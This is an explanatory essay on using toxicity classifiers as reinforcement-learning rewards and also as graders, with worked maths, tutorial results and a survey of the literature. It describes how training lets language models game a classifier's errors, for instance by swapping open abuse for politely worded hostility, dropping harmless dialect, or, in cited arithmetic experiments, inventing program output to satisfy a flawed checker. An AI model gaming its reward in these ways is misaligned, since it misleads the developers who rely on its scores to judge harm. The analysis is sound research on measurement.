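# Toxicity classifiers as training rewards: why one automated judge cannot also measure the harm

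## What is a toxicity classifier, and how does it become a reward?

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely readers are to find a piece of text toxic, usually from 0 to 1. News sites and forums use these classifiers to help moderators get through more comments than people could read unaided. Developers of language models, which generate text by continuing a prompt, use them to measure how much abuse a model produces and to reduce it. One way to reduce it is reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a number (the reward) for each output and shifts towards outputs with higher rewards. Here the reward is based on the classifier's score, so text rated less toxic gets a higher reward. If the score then improves, the developer may report that the model has become less harmful. How far that report can be trusted depends first on what the score measures.

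### Toxicity, hate speech and harm

Most of the research takes its definition from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hate speech is a narrower category, which Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) define in *Learning from the Worst* as abuse that targets a group characteristic such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. The comment "Whoever wrote this editorial is a fool" is therefore toxic but not hate speech, and Vidgen and colleagues classify personal insults as "Not Hate". An argument for barring members of one religion from public office is hate speech even if it is worded politely.

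Harm is the damage to people that makes toxicity worth measuring. Jigsaw describes a silencing effect in which harassment makes people less likely to take part online, with marginalised groups suffering most. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) adds worse mental health and violence against those groups. Whether a message does harm depends only partly on its wording, since the same sentence can be a joke between friends or a threat from a stranger. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) also points to harmful biases in language models that appear only statistically, over many samples, and that the usual definition of toxicity leaves out. A classifier's score is thus a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for toxicity, which covers only some of the harm.

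### From human labels to a score

Suppose ten people read the comment about the editorial and seven mark it as toxic. The developer turns their answers into a label, either the majority verdict or the fraction 0.7, and does the same for many thousands of other comments. Training then adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. The classifier can then score text that nobody has labelled.

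A common design ends in two raw outputs called logits, one for "neutral" and one for "toxic". They can be any number, positive or negative. Say that the comment gets −0.5 for neutral and 1.5 for toxic. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the pair into a probability:

P(toxic) = e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.88

The probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding 10 to both would leave it at 0.88. To get a yes or no, the user picks a threshold. The comment counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7, but not at 0.9.

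Perspective's main score began with labels like these. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. The score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic. Welbl and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure severity, so a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be seen as toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not more severe.

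Researchers disagree about whether users can read the score literally as a probability. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats it as one because Jigsaw calibrated the scores, meaning that it adjusted them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. In such a collection, a score of 0.8 means the odds are four to one that a text is toxic. If only one text in twenty is toxic, the same evidence gives a probability of about 17%. The ranking of texts stays the same, but a score above 0.5 no longer means that a text is more likely toxic than not.

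### The two classifiers that recur

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. According to Rieder and Skop, the project grew out of a meeting between a Jigsaw team and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and it was meant for websites with comment sections. The training text came from Wikipedia discussion pages, *The New York Times* and other news sites. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for the tool, told Tech Brew that her team had been thinking about people talking to each other, and that testing language models came later (*How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*). By then Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all using it to test language models. Jigsaw will close the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

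Vidgen and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Sheffield and Facebook's (now Meta's) AI research group built the other classifier to detect hate speech online. Twenty trained annotators wrote texts meant to fool a classifier, and other annotators checked the labels. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the results, and the annotators tried to fool that one in the next round. From the second round on, half of the entries were minimal rewrites that flipped the label, for instance by changing the target of an insult from black people to the local council. The four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful, all in English and all written for the dataset.

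The version that developers download from Hugging Face is, according to its model card, *LFTW R4 Target*, the classifier that annotators attacked in the fourth round. It was therefore trained on data from only the first three rounds, plus 468,928 entries from eleven older hate and toxicity datasets. It is built on RoBERTa, a neural network for analysing text, and has about 125 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Some of the older datasets did not separate hate from general abuse, so the boundary the classifier learned may not match its makers' definition of hate.

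Neither group had language model output in mind. In a small check of how this affected Perspective, Gehman and colleagues found that their own judgements agreed with its scores on 88% of 100 web documents, but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

### Ways to use the score

The simplest use of a toxicity classifier is to filter a language model's training data. Welbl and colleagues scored a large web corpus with Perspective, dropped every document that scored above a threshold, and trained on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of the documents, while 0.05 kept 22%.

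Developers can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene as it writes. In the same work, Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier. Their program generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and returned the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualified. PPLM, a steering method, instead uses a small classifier to nudge the language model's internal activations towards text that scores as non-toxic.

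Using the score as a reward changes the language model's parameters, so the changed behaviour remains even if the developer switches the classifier off after training. The search is also far more intensive than picking the best of four samples. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the reward to score two million prompt-and-output pairs in a single run in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper on this kind of training. Training of that length has many chances to find whatever kind of text scores well, harmless or not.

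### The reinforcement-learning loop

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, provides working code for the loop in its tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*. The R4 Target classifier supplies the reward. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is an algorithm that changes a model in small, bounded steps. One round works as follows.

1. The program draws a prompt: the first 10 to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a sentence from the web. The tutorial keeps only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, so that the model produces enough toxic text to learn from. Without that selection there is little to correct; four small models averaged between 0.008 and 0.020 on the classifier's scale.
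2. The language model continues the prompt by about 30 tokens.
3. The classifier takes the continuation and returns its two logits. The neutral logit is the reward.
4. PPO compares the reward with the one it expected. It then adjusts the language model's parameters so that continuations which did better than expected become more probable, and those which did worse become less so.

Then the loop starts again with new prompts. No person looks at the outputs while it runs. Human judgement enters only through labels that people gave earlier, to other texts. (Jigsaw's own guidance for Perspective, as Rieder and Skop report, advises against fully automated moderation, on the ground that such models will always make some mistakes.)

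Hugging Face tried both the raw logit used in step 3 and the probability of "neutral" as the reward, and found that training ran more smoothly with the logit. A plausible reason is that probabilities flatten out near 1. If a continuation's neutral and toxic logits go from 2 and −2 to 4 and −4, its probability of being neutral rises only from 0.982 to 0.9997, while the neutral logit doubles. But using the logit also means that training keeps rewarding extra certainty about text that was already inoffensive. And because the reward leaves out the toxic logit, a text with logits of 5 and 4 would get a higher reward than one with 2 and −2, even though the softmax gives the first only a 73% chance of being neutral.

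Left to maximise such a number, a model can drift into text that scores well and reads like nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues expected exactly this when they used a classifier of product reviews as a reward, and they added a cost for moving away from the base model, the language model as it was before this training. The full objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt and y a continuation. π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to y after x; π₀ is the base model, which stays frozen. The reward r(x, y) is the classifier's score, and E stands for the average over prompts from the training set and continuations that π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

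KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

It is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and it grows as π favours continuations that are unlikely under the base model. The coefficient β, which is zero or greater, sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives a continuation a probability of 1% and the trained model gives it 10%. The natural logarithm of the ratio between them is about 2.3, so with β at 0.2 the program subtracts 0.46 from the continuation's reward. At β = 0, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the base model drops out of the objective, and training may wipe out abilities the model already had.

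Ziegler and colleagues gave the penalty several jobs. It keeps the outputs varied and coherent, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward is valid. It has no information about toxicity, though, and the best possible solution to the objective makes this plain. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) derives that solution, which in the notation used here is

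π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal trained model is the base model reweighted by the classifier. If one continuation's reward is 3 points higher than another's, its odds against the other rise about twentyfold at β = 1 and about four-hundredfold at β = 0.5. The factor is the same whether the 3 points reflect a real difference in toxicity or a mistake by the classifier.

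This method is still in use. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trains with PPO on the same classifier's scores, using prompts from the same dataset as the tutorial.

### The RealToxicityPrompts test

That dataset is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released in 2020 and which became the standard test of how readily a language model produces toxic text. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random sample would have contained very little toxic text. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first halves as prompts. Of the roughly 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 are toxic by Perspective's score.

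To test a model, the researcher has it write 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and scores them all with Perspective. The researcher then computes two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Both metrics depend on a model's worst output for each prompt. For example, a test might have two prompts, with 24 continuations of the first scoring 0.1 and one scoring 0.9, and all 25 continuations of the second scoring 0.4. Expected maximum toxicity would be 0.65 and toxicity probability would be 0.5, although the average score would be only 0.27. Taking 25 samples also makes rare events look common. A model with a 2.6% chance of crossing the toxicity threshold on each try will cross it at least once in 25 tries about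 48% of the time.

Gehman and colleagues measured a toxicity probability of 48% for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts and 88% on toxic ones. The expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 and 0.75, respectively. GPT-3, a far larger model, did no better. Some of the high scores may be due more to the 20-token limit than to the model. Welbl and colleagues observed that 20 tokens can be too few to judge a text by, and that the cut-off can turn an innocent word into a rude one.

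Researchers still rank methods by these two numbers. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), the larger version of GPT-2 has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 and a toxicity probability of 0.254, which fall to 0.218 and 0.044 after training with PPO. Other papers compute the same metrics with a different classifier. *UniDetox* (2025), for example, uses Detoxify, an open-source alternative to Perspective. A score of 0.5 from one classifier need not mean the same as a 0.5 from the other, so results are comparable only between models scored by the same classifier.

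## What does a score mean when the same classifier trains and grades the model?

In its detoxification tutorial, Hugging Face used the R4 Target classifier three times. The developers scored four small language models with it and picked GPT-Neo 125M as their smallest test case because its score was the highest. They then used the classifier's neutral logit as the training reward. Finally, they measured the results with the toxicity metric from "evaluate", Hugging Face's library of ready-made tests. According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, that metric runs R4 Target unless the user names another model, so the same classifier supplied the reward and graded the result.

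### The tutorial's results

The developers tested the models on toxic comments from wiki_toxic, a dataset not used in training. They had each model continue the comments by 30 tokens and scored 400 examples per model. The models were GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The last column below is not in the tutorial, but follows from the tutorial's standard deviations.

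| Model | Mean score before | Mean score after | Change | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | −0.048 | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | −0.097 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | −0.019 | 0.9 |

A standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance would produce between two samples. For GPT-J the standard deviations are 0.303 and 0.280, so the standard error of the difference is

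√(0.303²/400 + 0.280²/400) ≈ 0.021

The fall of 0.019 is smaller than that. If training had done nothing at all, a gap of this size or larger would still turn up more than a third of the time. (The calculation treats the two sets of outputs as unrelated. If both models continued the same 400 comments, a paired comparison might be more precise, but it would need the individual scores, and Hugging Face gives only means and standard deviations.)

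The standard deviations are also nearly twice the means, which implies that most outputs score close to 0 and a few score close to 1. GPT-J's improvement is equivalent to about eight of 400 outputs changing from certain hate to certain not-hate, and GPT-Neo 2.7B's is equivalent to about 39. Hugging Face describes the gap as clear for GPT-Neo 2.7B but less clear for GPT-J.

GPT-Neo 2.7B's score fell by half, a drop of five standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. It is still unclear whether the harm also fell.

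### Two numbers from one calculation

A widely copied course exercise uses the same arrangement to train FLAN-T5, a Google language model, to write less toxic summaries of conversations. *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023) gives the code and output of a full run. Before training starts, the exercise passes two sample sentences through R4 Target.

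One sentence reports that somebody told Tommy he didn't like a film. Its logits are 3.114 for "not hate" and −2.490 for "hate". The reward is the "not hate" logit, 3.114. The reported toxicity is the softmax probability of "hate":

1 / (1 + e^(3.114 + 2.490)) ≈ 0.0037

The reward and the reported toxicity both come from a single pass of the sentence through the classifier. Fernando remarks that it is "no surprise" that the evaluator returns the reward model's own probabilities. As a result, if the "hate" logit doesn't change, any increase in the reward lowers the reported toxicity by arithmetic, whatever the text is about.

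In the other sentence, the speaker tells Tommy that the film was "terrible, dumb and stupid". The logits are −0.692 and 0.372, which give a 74% probability of hate. But the target is a film, not a group of people, so the sentence is a false positive by the definition of hate on Hugging Face's card. The card's own demonstration has the same problem, since "he is a douchebag" scores 0.86 although the insult has nothing to do with any group.

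A developer who wants less rudeness of every kind might not mind the second mistake. The film sentence is harder to excuse, because a summary should report what people said. A model that learns to write "didn't like the movie" when the speaker called it terrible, dumb and stupid gains 3.8 points of reward. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, at β = 1, that gain multiplies the odds of the bland version by about 45. The reported toxicity falls from 0.74 to 0.004, even though the summary is less accurate and doesn't make anyone safer.

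### What happened in the exercise

Fernando's training run had only ten PPO steps of 16 conversations each, and the evaluation used 11 test items. The code specifies ten, but its loop processes one more. Mean toxicity rose from 0.0297 before training to 0.0434 after it, an increase of 46%, which the program prints as an "improvement" of −45.99%. The difference is only about 0.6 of a standard error, so 11 summaries are too few to show whether training raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged.

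The exercise also scores the conversation and summary together as one text, both for the reward and for the final measurement. The conversations run from 200 to 1,000 characters, and training cannot change them. Every score therefore depends partly on what the people in the conversation said. If they insult each other, even a polite summary may get a poor score.

Fernando printed 20 pairs of summaries, from before and after training, with their rewards. The reward rose in eight and fell in 12. The largest gain, from 0.56 to 1.39, came from a quarrel about smoking that begins "It smells like an ashtray in here!" The earlier summary was nearly gibberish and contained the word "rape". The later one is easier to read, but in it one partner thinks the other smells like an ashtray, which is inaccurate and arguably ruder than the original remark about the room.

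Another learner, slopez, ran the same exercise and got a result in the opposite direction, but was also dissatisfied with it. In *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, slopez reported a 10% lower mean toxicity and then looked at the pair of summaries with the largest gain in reward. Both were garbled accounts of a woman called Alice, a sick mother and a cancelled visit, and neither contained any abuse. From this, slopez concluded that the model had learned to game Meta's classifier and nothing else of practical value. If slopez kept the default of 11 test items, a 10% change is well within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that the model learned even that.

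### Splitting a score change into harm and error

A careful developer could fix much of what is wrong with these small examples by taking more samples and scoring only the output, but one difficulty would remain however well they ran the test.

Take an output y, and let s(y) be the classifier's score for it. Let h(y) be the score that a perfect measure of harm would give on the same scale. No such measure exists, but the idea is enough for the argument. The classifier's error is the difference between the two:

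e(y) = s(y) − h(y)

The error is positive when harmless text gets a high score and negative when harmful text gets a low one. Write S, H and E for the averages of s, h and e over a model's outputs. Then S = H + E for the base model and also for the trained model. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

ΔS = ΔH + ΔE

where Δ means the value after training minus the value before. The change in score is the change in harm plus the change in the classifier's error. This holds by definition, for any classifier and any method of training. The developer knows ΔS and wants ΔH, but has one equation with two unknowns.

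For GPT-Neo 2.7B, ΔS is −0.097. Harm could have fallen by 0.097 with no change in error. Equally, harm could have fallen by 0.03 and error by 0.067, or harm could have risen by 0.02 while error fell by 0.117. Running the classifier on more outputs can't distinguish these cases, because it gives the same equation with the same two unknowns.

An example shows how much these possibilities differ. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, 170 in all. After the model is trained, the classifier flags 121.

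| | Harmful outputs | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Trained model: less harm | 30 | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Trained model: fewer false positives | 100 | 80 | 41 | 121 |
| Trained model: more false negatives | 100 | 31 | 90 | 121 |

The developer sees only the last column. If training cut the harm, the number of harmful outputs fell by 70%, and the drop from 170 to 121 understates the improvement. If training removed false positives, the model now avoids harmless wording that used to set off the classifier, such as calling a film stupid, but is as harmful as before. If training added false negatives, the model has moved from open abuse to hostility in polite language. A real trained model would probably show a mixture of the three.

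Errors don't always spoil a comparison. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost, because the extra two kilos are in both readings and cancel out. Similarly, a researcher comparing two language models that were developed without the classifier can hope that the classifier's errors are about equal for both, so that ΔE is close to zero.

When a model has been trained on the classifier's score, we can't assume that a lower score means the harm fell while the error stayed the same. Suppose the reward is 1 − s, where the score s is the sum of the harm h and the classifier's error e. Lowering e by 0.1 then raises the reward exactly as much as lowering h by 0.1. The training program has access only to the sum, so it changes the model's outputs in whatever way lowers s.

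The classifier's accuracy figures don't establish what a score means after training either, because they measure its errors on its test texts. The base model's outputs may resemble those texts, but the trained model's outputs are different, since training selected them for low scores.

### Why new test prompts are not enough

Machine-learning researchers normally guard against overfitting by testing a model on data it did not see in training. Hugging Face did this with its wiki_toxic comments, and Fernando used separate conversations for training and testing. This is good practice, and it rules out one explanation for a better score, that the model learned to behave well only on the prompts it trained on.

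The test set tests how the model responds to new prompts, but the same classifier scores those responses, with the same errors. If R4 Target rates harsh words about films as more toxic than they are, it will do so on the test set too, and a model that has learned to leave such words out will score well there.

More test data would not reduce the uncertainty about the split between ΔH and ΔE. Testing 40,000 outputs instead of 400 would shrink the standard error of GPT-J's ΔS from about 0.021 to 0.002. But the standard error reflects only random variation in which prompts and outputs were sampled. An error that the classifier makes on every text of a certain kind does not average out as the sample grows.

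### What the score does show

A lower score from the training classifier is evidence that the optimisation worked, meaning that the model has shifted towards text this classifier rates as less toxic. If the prompts are new, the shift is more than memorisation. If there is no clear improvement even on the classifier that supplied the reward, as with GPT-J, the developer should look for a problem in the training.

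For some research, a score from the classifier that trained the model is enough. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tests a way to make reinforcement learning more efficient. Normally a language model gets one reward for a whole continuation, with no indication of which words earned it. Cao and colleagues had a second language model mark toxic spans, and turned the marks into extra rewards for individual tokens. The main reward was 1 minus the Perspective score, and Perspective also graded the result. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity probability was 52.0% for GPT-2, 4.4% after ordinary PPO and 0.7% with the extra rewards.

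This is a sound comparison of training methods. Both optimised the same reward, so the reward is the right measure of which did so better, and one method achieved more of it. Cao and colleagues say they treat the main rewards as "the ultimate indicators of performance". But they also describe the result as better detoxification, which is a claim about the text. The scores support that claim only to the extent that Perspective's errors were the same before and after training. The paper's human evaluation covered a separate experiment on summarising Reddit posts, not the detoxified models.

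### Perspective as reward and as grader

Cao and colleagues took their test from *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), an influential paper that had already used Perspective both to train the model and to grade it. Quark is an alternative to PPO. It samples continuations from the model, scores them and sorts them into five groups from worst to best. It then trains the model on all five groups, with a special token in front of each text to mark its group. At test time it puts the best group's token in front of the prompt, and the model writes a continuation like the ones in that group. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.196, and its toxicity probability from 52.0% to 3.5%.

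Lu and colleagues also tested the model on WritingPrompts, a dataset of story prompts that differ a good deal from the web text it had trained on. The toxicity probability fell from 61.0% to 1.8%, which is strong evidence that the new behaviour carries over to other kinds of prompt. But Perspective also produced these scores, so its errors remain in the result.

In a side experiment, Lu and colleagues trained only on the best-scoring group. The toxicity probability on their validation prompts fell to 1.4%, compared with 3.5% for the normal method, but the model's text became much more repetitive. A measure of how many of its two-word sequences were distinct dropped from 0.79 to 0.43. They could not have seen this from the toxicity score alone, and noticed it because they measured variety separately. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the top group.

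They were also more cautious than many who later used their numbers. They had people compare outputs directly and warned that a model trained with Perspective as its reward inherits Perspective's biases and limitations.

Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained their own classifier for the reward and graded with Perspective. On toxic prompts, the toxicity probability for the small version of GPT-2 fell from 70% to 4%. Because the classifiers were different, this drop cannot come merely from training on the score used for grading, as it can in the FLAN-T5 exercise. But the reward classifier learned from about 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels. If both classifiers learned the same mistakes from similar labels, GPT-2 could exploit a mistake in the reward classifier and also get a better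 score from Perspective.

### The survey of 241 papers

Hartmann and colleagues provide the widest view of how researchers have used Perspective. They found 241 papers that use or study it, of which 18 are critiques. They sorted the other 223 by use:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline in research on detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
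| Filtering training data | 29 |

The survey has no category for papers that used Perspective as a reward, so it doesn't show how often reinforcement learning uses the same classifier to train and grade a model. It does show that 140 papers used Perspective as a measuring instrument or a filter, and that its errors carried over into their findings.

Their argument about circularity concerns labels and filters. Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and then tested the models against Perspective or against benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. One example they cite is RealToxicityPrompts, where Perspective's scores determined which prompts counted as toxic and Perspective also grades the continuations.

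Filtering training data with the same classifier that grades the model can cause this problem too. Suppose Perspective gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in some dialect. A developer who filters with it removes those sentences, and a language model trained on the remaining text rarely writes in that dialect. Perspective then gives the model a low toxicity score, partly because of its own error, and the evaluation doesn't show that the dialect is missing. Welbl and colleagues kept their output filter separate from their grader, but many others did not.

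Researchers have tested Perspective against human labels, but Hartmann and colleagues argue that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually go back to the same annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data. Agreement with those labels shows that the classifier reproduces the scheme, but even high accuracy may not show whether the scheme captures toxicity.

The equation above implies that a shared error stays invisible, so that point needs no experiment. Hartmann and colleagues also claim that the loop amplifies errors, but they do not measure the amplification. They acknowledge in their position paper that this claim rests on qualitative evidence and their search of the literature. The case is stronger for rewards than for the labels and filters they discuss, because a filter applies the classifier's errors once, whereas reinforcement learning uses the same classifier at every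 step.

### Recent practice

Recent work still uses classifiers in the reward. *Text Detoxification* (2025) trains a model to rewrite toxic sentences, using a reward that combines a classifier's probability of "non-toxic" with a measure of how much of the meaning is preserved. Measuring meaning makes it harder to score well by deleting content, but it doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

Old closed-loop results also reappear in newer papers. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*, from November 2025, reprints the exact scores that Lu and colleagues published for PPO and Quark, but gives the unmodified GPT-2 an expected maximum toxicity of 0.385 instead of their 0.527. The apparent fall from 0.385 to 0.218 with PPO therefore combines two separate measurements. Combining them also makes the steering method PPLM look much worse than the unmodified model, with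 0.520 against 0.385, although it was marginally better in the original table.

The same table ranks methods that trained directly on Perspective's score alongside methods that never used it as a reward. The top two in 2022, Quark and PPO, both trained on Perspective's score. They may have ranked highest because reinforcement learning reduces toxicity better, or because they were trained to optimize the same score used to rank them. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

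*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) uses Perspective to grade its method but not to train it. A language model finds the toxic passages in its own output, rewrites them, and is trained to prefer the rewritten versions. The paper compares this with CMD, an older method that uses Perspective to build its training data. The share of toxic outputs was 26.8% for the original model, 14.4% with CMD and 11.4% with the new method. Any advantage from access to the grader would have gone to CMD, so the result is more convincing than if only the new method had used Perspective in training.

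In the work closest to Hugging Face's tutorial, *RL-IF* (October 2026), Liu, Tang and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B with PPO, using a classifier by Vidgen and colleagues as the reward. They wanted to speed up training by discarding examples that would do damage later. They report reaching the same test toxicity more than three times as fast. To guard against a closed loop, they graded 200 outputs with a different classifier, in three runs for each method.

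The classifier they chose comes from DaNLP, a toolkit for Danish. Hugging Face's card uses it to show how to load an alternative model, with the same two English sentences as before. It scores "She went to the library" at 0.0176 and "he is a douchebag" at 0.0203, whereas R4 Target gives them 0.0002 and 0.8564. Two sentences are a very small test, but the result is a poor sign for a classifier used to grade English text. Liu and colleagues also compared the fluency and variety of their outputs with those of ordinary PPO "at matched toxicity", and that match depends on the same classifier. Their grade no longer comes from the reward model, but the Danish classifier's error on English is unknown, so the change in score still cannot be converted into a change in harm.

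## What does training do to an imperfect score?

A toxicity classifier's errors can cancel out in a comparison between texts that nobody wrote to get a good score, but they don't cancel out once training rewards them. The size of the resulting gap between the score and the actual harm depends on the kind of error and on how strongly the developer optimizes the model for the score.

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a remark now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen. The most important distinction for toxicity scores is whether their errors are random or follow a pattern.

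### Random error

Suppose all of a model's outputs are equally harmful, and their scores vary around 0.30 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a program repeatedly samples four outputs and keeps the one with the lowest score, the kept scores will average about 0.20. The kept outputs are just as harmful as the rest, because the program has only selected scores that fell low by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

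Real outputs do differ in harm, so selection picks up some real improvement and some luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an OpenAI paper, work out the proportions. If the true quality X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, each extra point on the proxy brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points of true quality. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The score exaggerates the progress, but more selection still means more progress.

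Training should be less sensitive to random error than picking the best of four. A toxicity classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so its random errors come from quirks of particular texts, such as an odd misspelling. A language model rarely writes the same 30-token continuation twice, so an adjustment that exploits one quirk doesn't improve the next text's score. Over thousands of samples, these errors should mostly cancel out.

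Experiments on mathematics problems partly support this. Because a program can check the answers, researchers can deliberately corrupt a known share of the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, and in another experiment, reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3 to 4.7 points.

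### Systematic error

A systematic error affects many texts in the same way, so a single change in the model's behaviour can exploit it repeatedly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared systematic and random errors by training small language models to add and subtract decimals. With a correct checker as the reward, the models went from about 20% correct answers to about 90%. Random errors in the checker slowed learning but made little difference to final accuracy.

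Egashira and colleagues then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen trigger word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it. It still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy levelled off below what it reached with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like Python code and invent the program's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of answer each trigger tends to appear in. If answers containing a common trigger are worse than average before training, rewarding the trigger makes the model give more bad answers.

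The opposite mistake, rejecting right answers, did less damage to accuracy. In the most extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. The models recovered after a delay, and Qwen did so by answering in Chinese. Similarly, a model could get a good toxicity score by avoiding a dialect the classifier penalises.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training turned out. One test compared a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on both sides with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it ended worse.

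Two more of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law are relevant to toxicity classifiers. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A classifier trained on web comments may score web comments reliably but give arbitrary scores to the unusual text that a heavily optimised model writes. In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a model replaces a slur with a euphemism but leaves the hostility in place. Their adversarial variant involves an agent that manipulates the measure for its own ends. The other variants don't require such an agent, since a model can learn to exploit a classifier's errors without representing the classifier.

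### An example with four types of text

An invented example shows how far a score and the harm can diverge. Imagine that a language model writes only four types of text, and that every text of one type gets the same score s. The reward is −s. The formula for the ideal trained model then becomes

new share = old share × e^(−s/β) / Z

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 0.2, the calculation looks like this:

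| Type of text | Score s | Old share | e^(−s/0.2) | Old share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and harmless | 0.02 | 70% | 0.905 | 0.6334 | 86.3% |
| Harmless, with identity terms or dialect | 0.60 | 10% | 0.050 | 0.0050 | 0.7% |
| Openly abusive | 0.95 | 10% | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |
| Politely worded hostility | 0.01 | 10% | 0.951 | 0.0951 | 13.0% |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 0.7344, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The mean score before training is

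0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.170

and the same sum with the new shares comes to 0.024. The developer can report that toxicity fell by 86%. But the harmful share, which is open abuse plus polite hostility, fell only from 20% to 13%, or by about a third. Open abuse has almost disappeared. So has harmless text with identity terms or dialect, which contributed more than a third of the original score. Polite hostility has become more common.

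If the developer weakens the penalty further, the score continues to improve:

| β | KL from base model | Mean score | Harmful share | Harmless identity or dialect text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.170 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.096 | 16% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.024 | 13% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 14% | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.017 | 28% | almost none |
| 0.005 | 0.66 | 0.015 | 51% | almost none |

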